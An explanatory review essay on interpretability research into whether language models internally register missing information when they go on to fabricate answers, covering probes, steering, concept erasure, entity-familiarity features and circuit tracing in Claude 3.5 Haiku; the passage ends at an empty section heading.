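# Do Language Models Internally Register Missing Information That They Go On to Fabricate?

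## What it means for a model to register that something is missing

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give a definite answer when information they need for it is missing. Suppose a user writes "Book me a flight to Paris" to an assistant with a booking tool that takes a destination, two dates and a number of passengers. The user has given no date, but the assistant enters 15 June. That date is a fabrication, meaning a specific answer, value or description that the model gives without indicating that neither the input nor its own knowledge supports it. The assistant could instead have abstained, by replying that it could not book without a date, or asked for the date, which is usually more useful.

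The example is close to ones that researchers use. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a booking tool with four required fields and a request that gives the destination and both dates but not the number of passengers. One passenger is a fair guess, unlike a date such as 15 June. *SilentProbe* (2026) connected twelve models to live web services. When a tool exposed all twenty of its fields, the models filled 5.4 on average for a task that needed three, and in one case 17. Some of the extra values may have been harmless defaults, but they included a pagination cursor, a bookmark that the service normally supplies.

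A person who finds the 15 June booking may well say that the assistant knew the date was missing. That could mean that something inside the model differs between a request with a date and one without, that this difference affects what the model does, or that the model would have mentioned the gap if asked. Researchers often intend only the first and weakest of these. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, use "the model knows" as shorthand for a signal that a simple reader can extract from the model's internal numbers before the reply begins, whether or not the model uses it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measures how much a model knows something by how well an observer can predict it from the internal state, and how much the model expresses it by how well an observer can predict it from the answer. Neither definition requires anything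 like awareness, and whether answering anyway would count as lying is a separate question.

### What there is to read inside a model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the list with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the list. This running list is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the list at the first layer encodes little more than which token it belongs to, while the list at the last layer yields a score for every token that could come next. The model uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

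The most interesting moment to examine is just before the reply, when the model has processed the whole request but written nothing. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, read the hidden states there, on the formatting tokens that separate the user's message from the reply, and found that layers near the middle of the model worked best. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, read the last layer at the first token of the reply. The choice of layer matters because the last layer is one step from the output, so its state may mostly reflect what the model is about to write.

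A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, to refuse some of them, and in many recent models to reason at length before answering. If a base model already has a signal that information is missing, that signal came from learning to predict text, and later fabrication may result from how post-training connects the signal to behaviour. Du and Hu found such a signal in base models for maths questions with no valid answer.

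### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from hidden states. The simplest kind needs nothing beyond averages. Imagine a model whose hidden states have two numbers instead of thousands. Researchers feed it many complete requests and many incomplete ones, and record the state at the end of each:

- Complete requests average (4, 1).
- Incomplete requests average (4, 3).

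Subtracting the first average from the second gives (0, 2). Scaled to length one, that is (0, 1), the direction along which "incomplete" increases. A state's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction. The complete average scores 1 and the incomplete average 3, so the natural threshold is the midpoint, 2. If a new request produces the state (7, 2.6), its score is 7 × 0 + 2.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is above 2, so the probe classifies the request as incomplete. The 7 is unlike the first number in either average, but it doesn't affect the result. It might reflect the topic or language of the request.

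*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this method, called mass-mean probing, to find a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Lavi and colleagues applied it to questions about a passage. They computed one candidate direction for each layer and formatting token, then kept the one that, when added to the hidden states, most increased the model's tendency to write "unanswerable". Because they selected it this way, the direction is tied to abstaining as well as to missing information. Other researchers fit the direction by logistic regression, which adjusts a weight for each number in the hidden state to separate the two groups as well as possible. Slobodkin and colleagues did this with 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions.

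The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three incomplete requests, the positive cases, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and gives three complete ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The incomplete requests scored 0.9 and 0.7 rank above all three complete ones, and the one scored 0.4 ranks above two. The probe therefore ranks eight of the nine possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

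That calculation uses no threshold, which is convenient but can hide a practical problem. With a threshold of 0.5, the same probe would miss one incomplete request and raise one false alarm. Lavi and colleagues found something similar when they applied a direction from one set of questions to another. The direction still separated the two groups, but the best threshold shifted. A high score may also come from wording that happens to accompany incomplete inputs.

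### Decodable, used, reportable

An absence signal is a pattern in a model's hidden states that lets an observer tell that needed information is missing. Three claims about such a signal are easy to confuse, and each needs its own experiment.

A successful probe shows that an outsider can decode the signal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) states that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, not whether the model causally uses it.

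To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and watch the output. In steering, they add a direction to the hidden states, or subtract it, while the model generates text. In the toy model, adding twice the direction (0, 1) to the average complete state (4, 1) gives the average incomplete state, (4, 3). The experimenter then checks whether the model abstains on a complete request. When Lavi and colleagues added their direction with enough strength, the model abstained in 96% of cases, and removing the direction pushed it towards answering. A careful experiment also includes a control with a random direction of the same size, as Du and Hu's did, because any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes.

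Concept erasure instead alters the hidden states so that no linear probe can recover the property. In the toy model, setting the second number to 2 for every request would do this. Slobodkin and colleagues erased answerability from the first reply token of Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, and its F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. (F1 is a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.) So Flan-UL2 was using the signal to some extent. But this result mostly concerns questions on which the model would otherwise have abstained, because erasure can't remove an abstention where the model was going to fabricate anyway.

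How well a probe can decode information from a model's hidden states does not always show whether the model uses that information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many rarely active features, some of which people can interpret. Removing features that only the probe relied on disturbed the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour, whereas removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the model's output far more often. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects and found that swapping certain middle-layer states flipped its answers, even though probes could recover little about the count from those states.

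A signal is reportable if the model can state it when asked. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 among other models, concludes that a model can report only a small part of what it represents. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, compared probing and asking on the same set of questions from Reddit users, some of which rested on a false assumption. Mean-difference directions picked out the faulty questions with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 across five models. Wagner also tried three ways of asking the models, such as whether the question's premise was sound, and the best AUROC was 0.67.

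If a model reports its internal state poorly, that is weak evidence that it cannot report it at all. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed a base model's hidden states and tested whether the model could report the location of the disturbance. It succeeded 37.7% of the time when the disturbance entered at layer 6 and 89.6% when it entered at layer 0. When the model is asked may also matter. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) interrupted reasoning models partway through unanswerable questions. In a notable share of the cases that would have ended in a made-up answer, the models correctly abstained when interrupted. Because a model can say "I don't know" by luck, the researchers also had the models explain why the question had no answer.

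### The fabricated-cases test

A probe can have an excellent AUROC and still not show whether the signal was present in the 15 June booking. Take 100 complete requests and 100 incomplete ones, and suppose the model abstains on 80 of the incomplete ones and fabricates on 20. If a probe ranks all 80 abstentions above every complete request but does no better than chance at telling the 20 fabrications from complete requests, its AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The probe has detected nothing in the cases where the model fabricated, so its score is not evidence that the model registers missing information and answers anyway, though most readers would take it that way. The probe may only have detected that the model was about to abstain.

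The remedy is to score the probe only on how well it separates the incomplete inputs that the model answered anyway from comparable complete inputs. In the example, the probe then scores 0.5. If a model fabricates mainly when a passage is close to the topic of the question, the complete inputs should have passages that are just as close.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the difficulty in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Just before the model replied, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin an abstention. Across ten models and three sets of questions, the gap between these scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811. But 27% of the unanswerable questions fell on the "answer" side, and the side matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain 97.6%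 of the time. These 27% are therefore almost the same set as the fabricated cases, and the 0.811 averages over them and all the other questions.

Nguyen and colleagues study "unsupported commitment", which they define as answering despite signals of unanswerability. But they count any unanswerable question that falls on the answering side, without checking that a signal was present for that question. They trained a detector on the internal components behind the gap, and it raised accuracy by 12.2 points. Needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test sets were evenly balanced, as the published rates imply, the share of unanswerable questions wrongly passed as answerable fell by only about five points, so most of the gain came from questions where nothing was missing.

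Some other results come closer to the test. Slobodkin and colleagues asked whether models represent unanswerability while producing a made-up answer. In their plots, the fabricated cases lie between the answerable questions and the ones the model correctly declined, which suggests that the signal is weaker but still present. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) trained one probe to detect whether a maths problem was solvable and another to detect whether the model's text treated it as solvable. The first probe's output differed less between fabricated and abstained replies than the second's did. They infer that fabrication leaves the underlying knowledge mostly intact. They may be right, but the first probe was also less accurate (0.655 to 0.872, against 0.831 to 0.937), and a noisier probe would tend to show a smaller difference anyway.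 The comparison also leaves out solvable problems, so it cannot show whether the fabricated cases differ from them.

If a model never abstains, the overall score and the score on fabricated cases are the same. One model in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* answered "yes" to all 1,703 items in a test of validity, while a probe on its hidden states separated valid items from invalid ones with a score of 0.964. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cautions that a model can always choose the same option while its scores for the other options still contain the correct answer. The probe is then right on every error, but the information also reached the output scores and was lost only in the final choice.

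### Kinds of absence

The complete input used for comparison depends on what is missing. If a fact is absent from a text, researchers can pair the same passage with a question it answers and one it does not. In an example from Lavi and colleagues, the passage states that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the unanswerable question asks what came after Early Gothic. If a request omits a detail, researchers can start with a complete request and delete that detail. *StateAlign* (2026) does this with a prompt that turns a question about tomorrow's weather in Lyon into "Can you check tomorrow's weather for my cycling trip?" The prompt also requires removing anything that would identify the city, and forbids placeholders that would reveal the gap.

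The same can be done with maths problems. The set that Xiros and colleagues used contains 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing essential information or adding a contradiction. Only the variants with information removed are missing something in the strict sense. When a user asks about a photo but attaches none, the complete version is the same message with the photo, and the two inputs differ so much that a probe should easily distinguish them.

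Test cases in which a fact is missing from the model's memory are harder to set up. A question about where a little-known footballer was born has an answer, so researchers must first establish whether the model knows it. Wagner's results are evidence against treating low confidence as a sign of missing information. The probability a model gave to its own words helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions.

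All of these differ from questions with no valid answer at all. An assistant that lacks a date can ask for it, but cot(−540°) is undefined, and no further information would give it a value. *AbstentionBench* (2025) treats the whole range, from underspecified requests to unanswerable questions, as calling for abstention, which is reasonable for judging behaviour. Du and Hu distinguish questions that break a formal rule, questions whose answer the evidence does not determine, and questions that assume something false. Their experiments give some reason to separate them, since steering that clearly changed several models' behaviour on impossible maths and code questions had weaker effects on questions about a passage.

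## Questions whose answer is not in the passage

Researchers first looked for an absence signal in reading comprehension, where the test is easy to build. They give a model a question and a passage that either contains the answer or doesn't. Slobodkin and colleagues did this in 2023 with Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). These models are old and far weaker than current ones, so their fabrication rates are a poor guide to how often today's assistants fabricate. The experiments are more relevant today than those rates, and other researchers have since repeated several of them on newer models.

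They used three sets of questions:

- **SQuAD 2.0:** people wrote unanswerable questions about a Wikipedia paragraph that look as though the paragraph should answer them.
- **Natural Questions:** these are real Google searches. To make one unanswerable, Slobodkin and colleagues paired it with the wrong paragraph from the right article, choosing the one closest in meaning to the question.
- **MuSiQue:** each question needs several facts from different paragraphs. To make one unanswerable, they swapped a paragraph it depended on for a similar one without the fact.

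Questions that are on the passage's topic but that the passage doesn't answer are important, because a model could detect that a passage about football is unrelated to a question about architecture without determining whether the passage answers it.

### What a hint in the prompt changes

In the ordinary prompt, Slobodkin and colleagues only told the model to answer the question, given the passage. They counted any reply such as "unanswerable" or "I don't know" as a flag. On SQuAD, Flan-T5's F1 for flagging unanswerable questions rose from 37.3 to 91.5 when they added an instruction on what to reply if the passage did not contain the answer. It rose from 5.7 to 85.6 on Natural Questions and from 8.2 to 74.7 on MuSiQue. The other two models also improved on every set. On answerable questions, the added instruction lowered the quality of the answers, also measured by F1, by an average of 8.3%.

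So Flan-T5 could tell most of the answerable SQuAD questions from the unanswerable ones when the prompt included the hint. That doesn't show whether it also did so under the ordinary prompt. The hint may have triggered a check that the model otherwise never made, in which case the ordinary prompt produced no internal signal of a missing answer for the model to ignore.

Slobodkin and colleagues trained a probe for each combination of model and dataset, using 800 examples and reading the last layer at the first token of the reply. With the ordinary prompt, the probes' F1 ranged from 75.5 to 90.4. For Flan-T5 on SQuAD, the hint more than doubled the model's own score but barely changed the probe's F1, which was 89.9 without the hint and 89.4 with it. The hint changed the probe's F1 by no more than about a point in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was OPT-IML on MuSiQue, where it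 raised the probe's F1 by more than nine points. The simplest explanation is that the models computed whether the passage contained the answer with or without the hint, and the hint changed what they did with that information.

### The fabricated cases

In Slobodkin and colleagues' plots of the hidden states, questions for which the model fabricated an answer formed a separate group between the answerable questions and those it correctly flagged as unanswerable. The researchers interpreted this position as a sign of uncertainty in the model.

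The plot is suggestive, but it shows only the three dimensions along which the states vary most, and it doesn't measure how far the fabricated cases overlap with the answerable ones. Slobodkin and colleagues did not run the fabricated-cases test, but their other figures allow a rough check.

With the ordinary prompt, Flan-T5 scored an F1 of 8.2 on MuSiQue, which means that it abstained on only about 4% of the unanswerable questions, unless a large share of its abstentions were mistaken. It therefore fabricated answers to nearly all the unanswerable questions. A probe that caught every abstention but couldn't distinguish questions with fabricated answers from answerable ones would get its best F1 by flagging every question. Since 1,316 of the 3,266 test questions are unanswerable, that F1 would be 57. The real probe scored 77.5, so it must have picked out many of the questions with fabricated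 answers.

The same reasoning works on SQuAD, where the probe scored 89.9 and flagging every question as unanswerable would score 67. It is much less convincing on Natural Questions, where the probe scored 86.1. Flagging every question would score 82 there because more than two thirds of the test questions are unanswerable.

On SQuAD and MuSiQue, the signal was present in many of the cases where Flan-T5 fabricated an answer, but it is less clear what the signal represents. At the last layer, the probe may have been detecting how close the model came to abstaining rather than an earlier assessment of the passage. The middle position in the plots would fit either explanation.

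### An abstention that came second

Another experiment by Slobodkin and colleagues shows that the models often came close to abstaining. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial replies at each step and returns the most probable one at the end. The researchers checked all the finished candidates and counted a question as flagged as unanswerable if any of them was an abstention. With three candidates, Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD rose from 50.1 to 65.4, and larger beams raised it further.

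Choosing "unanswerable" whenever it appeared among the candidates lowered F1 on answerable questions by at most 8.7 points across all the models, datasets and beam sizes, and most losses were smaller. If it appeared for every question, this would have ruined the answers to those questions. So in a fair number of the fabricated cases, an abstention was among the model's leading candidates but ranked below a made-up answer.

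In the erasure experiment, Flan-UL2's F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, mainly because of questions on which the model would otherwise have abstained. Slobodkin and colleagues also repeated the search through the runner-up answers after the erasure, and F1 for that search fell from 65.4 to 32.7. Searching the runners-up therefore added about 15 points before the erasure but only 1.5 after it. Those 15 points came from questions where the model's first choice was a fabrication and an abstention ranked below it, so the signal was apparently helping to place the abstention among the runners-up.

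In many of Flan-UL2's fabrications, the signal did raise the score of an abstention, but not by enough. It therefore seems too simple to say, as people often do of these results, that the model registers the missing information and ignores it.

The erasure result warrants caution, partly because Slobodkin and colleagues applied the erasure to only one model and one dataset. They also applied it at the last layer, where a change to the hidden state directly affects the scores for the next token, so some effect was to be expected. The erasure also reduced the share of answerable questions that Flan-UL2 answered exactly right, from 87.1% to 82.0%. An intervention in the middle of the network would reveal more about how the model arrives at its choice.

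### A direction chosen for its effect

Lavi and colleagues, whose work appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, did intervene there. They used instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. They selected directions from layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 and layers 26 and 27 of 48 in Gemma 3. They kept the three earlier datasets and added RepLiQA, which uses human-written documents about invented places and events so that a model can't answer from memory.

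These models still often fabricated answers. With an ordinary prompt, Llama 3 abstained on 30.1% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions and 15.4% of the RepLiQA ones. A prompt that told it to check first whether the passage contained the answer raised those figures to 57.3% and 41.9%, a much smaller effect than the hint had on Flan-T5.

Lavi and colleagues chose the direction that did most to make the model write "unanswerable", measured by the average log-odds of the word's first token, "un". If adding a direction raises the probability of "un" from 0.2 to 0.8, the log-odds rise from −1.4 to 1.4. Unlike training an ordinary probe, choosing a direction this way guarantees that the model responds to it.

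It also makes the later steering result less impressive than it sounds. They picked the direction because it produced abstention, and then found that it produced abstention. At full strength the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and also on 95.2% of answerable ones, so the push simply overrode the passage. When they subtracted the direction, abstention fell to 2.0% on answerable questions but only to 19.4% on unanswerable ones. Either the subtraction was too weak, or the models had some other route to abstaining. (Du and Hu, steering along a direction of their own, got only weak effects on passage questions.)

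Every input that Lavi and colleagues probed included the instruction to abstain when necessary. Their direction may therefore measure only whether the model is about to write "unanswerable", in which case it would not show whether the model registers missing information when it fabricates an answer.

Their published rates allow a check on this too. Llama 3 abstained on 57.3% of the unanswerable SQuAD questions, and the direction flagged 80.3% of them. In the worst case, the direction flagged every question on which the model abstained, which leaves 23 in every 100 that the direction flagged and the model answered. The model answered 42.7 in every 100, so the direction must have flagged at least 54% of the questions for which the model fabricated an answer. It flagged only 14.8% of the answerable questions. The table repeats this calculation for each dataset, assuming that both rates cover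 the same test questions.

| Model and dataset | Unanswerable questions the model answered | Share of those the direction flagged, at least | Answerable questions the direction flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SQuAD | 42.7% | 54% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3, RepLiQA | 58.1% | 93% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3, Natural Questions | 36.3% | 45% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3, MuSiQue | 10.9% | no minimum | 23.5% |
| Gemma 3, SQuAD | 35.1% | 48% | 13.2% |
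| Gemma 3, RepLiQA | 66.9% | 86% | 12.6% |
| Gemma 3, Natural Questions | 21.0% | 21% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3, MuSiQue | 17.7% | no minimum | 20.0% |

On MuSiQue, both models abstained more often than the direction flagged a question, so the calculation gives no minimum. For Gemma 3 on Natural Questions, the minimum is no higher than the false-alarm rate. In the remaining five rows, the minimum is about twice the false-alarm rate for Llama 3 on Natural Questions and more than three times that rate in the other four, so the direction doesn't merely predict abstention.

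### Could it just be the wording?

The RepLiQA rows are the least trustworthy evidence in the table, even though they look the strongest, because the unanswerable questions are evidently worded differently from the answerable ones. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions, without the passages, and it separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.982. A direction could therefore separate them almost perfectly by responding to the wording, without any information about whether the document contains the answer.

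SQuAD is a much more reliable test than RepLiQA. Zhang and colleagues' text classifiers scored between 50.6% and 54.3% on it, where guessing would score 50%. Probes on the hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, read before the reply began, reached AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.934 on articles held out from training. The SQuAD rows, where the direction detected at least around half of the fabricated cases, therefore deserve more weight than the more striking RepLiQA rows.

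Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to the fabricated-cases test, though they didn't design it for that purpose. Each model wrote one answer to each of 11,873 SQuAD questions, and a probe then either kept the answer or replaced it with an abstention. For Gemma 2, this raised the average score from 70.65 to 78.85 out of 100. Replacing an answer can raise the score only if the question was unanswerable and the model had answered it, so every gain is a fabricated case that the probe caught. Rejecting answers at random would not have raised the score, because abstaining on every question would score only about 50. The 8.2-point increase is net of the good answers that the probe replaced, so the probe caught at least 970 fabrications.

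For Qwen2.5 the gain was 1.19 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Qwen2.5 had started from 81.51, so it had less to gain.

They compared the probe with a simpler method that used only the probability the model assigned to the prescribed abstention. For Gemma 2, that method scored 78.12, less than a point below the probe, and the difference could be due to chance. For Qwen2.5, it scored about one point below. So most of the useful information in the hidden states was also present in the output scores. This fits what Slobodkin and colleagues found in lower-ranked replies three years earlier, with very different models.

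### Does the same signal appear in other datasets?

A probe that is trained on SQuAD and works only on SQuAD has probably learned something specific to that dataset. Slobodkin and colleagues tested each probe on the other two datasets. The scores dropped but stayed well above those of first-layer probes, and the researchers concluded that the probes had found a fairly abstract property. But the first layer is a weak comparison, because its state at the first reply token holds little beyond that token's identity. Beating it doesn't rule out that the probes rely on superficial cues in the passage or question.

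Lavi and colleagues compared their direction with a logistic-regression classifier of the kind Slobodkin and colleagues had used, and with the models' own abstentions. They scored each method by macro-average F1, which averages the F1 for answerable questions and the F1 for unanswerable ones. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the averages were:

| Method | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 |
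|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Direction | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Model's own abstentions, with the instruction to abstain | 72.2 | 75.7 |

The share of unanswerable questions that the classifier caught fell by an average of 30.2% on datasets it had not seen, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

Much of the remaining error came from the threshold, since the direction from MuSiQue already ranked the SQuAD questions well. With Llama 3, it caught only 18.5% of unanswerable SQuAD questions at its original threshold. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled SQuAD examples, it caught 78.1%, and its macro-average F1 rose from 51.0 to 82.5, close to the score of the direction from SQuAD itself.

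They did not reset the classifier's threshold in the same way, though, so the comparison favors the direction. With the original thresholds, the direction was significantly better than the classifier, by one of their two statistical tests, in 7 of the 12 dataset pairings for each model. When MuSiQue was the test set, the classifier did better by 8.4 to 12.2 points.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, got more discouraging results when they went further from SQuAD. They worked with Gemma 2 and looked for single features of a sparse autoencoder that predicted answerability on 2,000 SQuAD examples. The best features were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD, and an ordinary linear probe about 90%. They then tried both on four other tasks:

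- short passages that leave out a detail, such as a report of an arrest that doesn't say where it happened;
- yes/no questions about a passage;
- equations that use a variable nobody has defined;
- requests for the age of a person, who is either a famous actor or an invented name.

The results were erratic. Several features and the linear probe did well on the equations at layer 31, but much worse at layer 20. The SQuAD features did badly on the yes/no questions, and the linear probe did badly on the actors. Training the linear probe on a different sample of SQuAD examples considerably changed its accuracy on the other tasks, even though the resulting probes were very similar. Each task had features that predicted answerability with over 80% accuracy, but a search on SQuAD alone did not reliably find them. Combining up to five features didn't help.

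The model may have several separate signals rather than a general one for "this can't be answered". The questions about actors support this explanation, because their text is complete and the answer depends on whether the model knows the person. A signal for information missing from a passage would not obviously cover that case. But Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy with a threshold fitted on SQuAD, so some of the failures they found may come from the threshold problem that Lavi and colleagues ran into.

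AUROC avoids that problem. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, used it to test how well probes transfer between datasets in six recent open models, including Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Probes trained on SQuAD scored 0.84 to 0.90 on MuSiQue, and probes trained on MuSiQue scored 0.77 to 0.90 on SQuAD. Their version of MuSiQue has the best control for wording, because each question appears twice, once with all the paragraphs it needs and once with one of them swapped for a similar paragraph that lacks the needed fact. A classifier based only on which words appeared scored 0.48 on these pairs, no better than guessing.

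This is good evidence that current models also carry a signal about whether a passage contains the answer, and that the signal isn't an artifact of phrasing. It does not show that the signal is present when they fabricate, because Kamiński and colleagues ran the models on these prompts without generating replies. They therefore could not separate the questions a model would have answered from those it would have declined.

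Lavi and colleagues also tested their directions on questions without passages. One set, SelfAware, includes questions that nobody can settle, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. With the threshold reset, the directions reached F1 scores between 71.3 and 78.7 on SelfAware. They reached only 59.1 to 61.9 on CREPE, a collection of online forum questions that contain false assumptions. The SelfAware result may be partly due to style, because Wagner found that a classifier using only the words of the question reached an AUROC of 0.87 on that set. The directions were not fitted to SelfAware's vocabulary, but a model may represent speculative questions differently from factual ones in ways that have little to do with missing information.

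### Answers that only look like fabrications

All these scores depend on the labels, and some labels are wrong. Lavi and colleagues reviewed 100 questions that their direction had misclassified, 50 from SQuAD and 50 from Natural Questions, and judged 26 to be mislabelled. Of the 25 misclassified Natural Questions items labelled unanswerable, 11 had the wrong label. One asks where in the body the ileum is, and its passage describes the ileum as the final part of the small intestine. A model that answers "in the small intestine" is right, but its answer is counted as fabrication, and a probe that classifies the question as answerable is marked wrong. Such label errors are concentrated among the cases counted as fabrication, because a competent model will answer these questions. They probably make models look somewhat worse, and the signal somewhat weaker, than they are.

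Even a correct label can mislead if it is taken to mean that any answer the model gives is fabricated. Another of the Natural Questions asks when the NBA added the three-point line, and the passage is about an indoor soccer league that used one. The passage lacks the answer, but a model may well have learned the year during training. If it gives that year, it has disregarded the passage without making anything up.

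## Names and facts the model does not know

When a user asks a question without attaching a passage, a model can draw only on what it learned in training. "Where was the player Wilson Brown born?" is a complete question with the same form as one about LeBron James, and only the name suggests that the model may not know the answer. To register that something is missing, the model would have to register a gap in its own memory.

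### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They asked the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known to a model if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

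They then searched for sparse-autoencoder features that were active on the last token of names in one group but not the other. A feature's score was the share of unknown names on which it was active, minus the share of known names. The researchers scored each feature separately on the four types of name and kept the one whose lowest score was highest, so a feature that responded only to obscure basketball players would not have been chosen. They chose a feature for known names in the same way. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

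In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features do not seem to measure only how predictable the words are, although famous names are easier to predict. When Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text, the correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token was below 0.07 for every feature and model they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B.

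This result comes close to passing the fabricated-cases test, although the researchers didn't present it that way. A base model that has to complete a sentence about someone's birthplace will rarely abstain, so the model made up facts for nearly all the unknown names. The feature distinguished those names from the known ones.

The evidence is limited because Ferrando and colleagues excluded names that a model knew only a little about, which are probably the hardest cases. The unknown-name feature also missed many names that should have been unknown. When they tested it on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended, it was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature was active on only 6%, so neither feature was active on at least 41% of the titles. Some new songs share a title with an older song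 or a common phrase, which may explain some of the misses.

### What happens when researchers change the features

Ferrando and colleagues then tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown names. They asked it 100 such questions while adding the unknown-name direction to its hidden states, and it declined almost every time. As a control, they added random features at the same strength. When they instead changed the model's weights so that no component could write along this direction, it declined much less often, so the chat model does use the signal.

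Adding the known-name feature had a smaller effect in the other direction, reducing abstention only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. It did lead Gemma to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, when the model would otherwise have declined to answer.

Gemma 2 2B had no information about the player Leo Barnhorst, but when asked where he was born, it made up the answer "Berlin, Germany". With a moderate push along the unknown-name direction, it replied that it had no access to such information. Stronger pushes produced erratic replies, one of which called him a soccer player. In the main experiments, the push was about twice the size of the hidden state. It is hard to infer from such a large disturbance how much the signal matters at its normal strength.

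Besides encouraging abstention, the unknown-name feature seems to interfere with factual recall. Certain attention heads, which move information between tokens, normally carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening this feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous. In some cases, the model may therefore have abstained because it could no longer retrieve the fact.

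The autoencoders behind these features were trained only on the base model. Their directions also change the chat model's behavior, which suggests that post-training connected an existing signal to declining to answer and did not have to create one. The signal was much more weakly connected to what the model says about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for the unknown ones. Steering shifted these answers as expected, but only slightly when it pushed unknown names towards "known".

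They also looked for a signal in the older Gemma 2B chat model by dropping every question it declined and comparing its right answers with its wrong ones. One feature, measured just before the reply, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary web text, the same feature was active on sentences about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. This result is suggestive because the feature appears to represent "unknown" in general and was more active before wrong answers, but the AUROC is only moderate.

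### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for the model that replaces its neurons with about 30 million mostly interpretable features. For a given prompt, they graphed which features activated or suppressed which others. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by changing the same features in the real model.

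The researchers first asked which sport Michael Batkin, whose name sounds invented, plays. When Haiku ran as a plain text predictor, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". Training on text rewards a guess here, because such a sentence normally ends with a sport. When a user asked the same question in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him.

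The graphs suggest the following steps:

1. The chat format by itself activates a group of "can't answer" features. These push the reply towards an apology before the content of the question has had any effect.
2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, apparently also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is one the model has learned about, such as Michael Jordan, the features for that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the earlier groups.
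4. With the apology suppressed, the features that favour naming a sport determine the reply, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

For Batkin, the third step never happens, so the default stays on. The model therefore needs only a detector for familiarity, not one for gaps in its memory. When there is a gap, nothing switches the default off.

Most of the interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question, and most effects required changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded they had found only part of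 the mechanism.

### When the name is familiar and the fact is not

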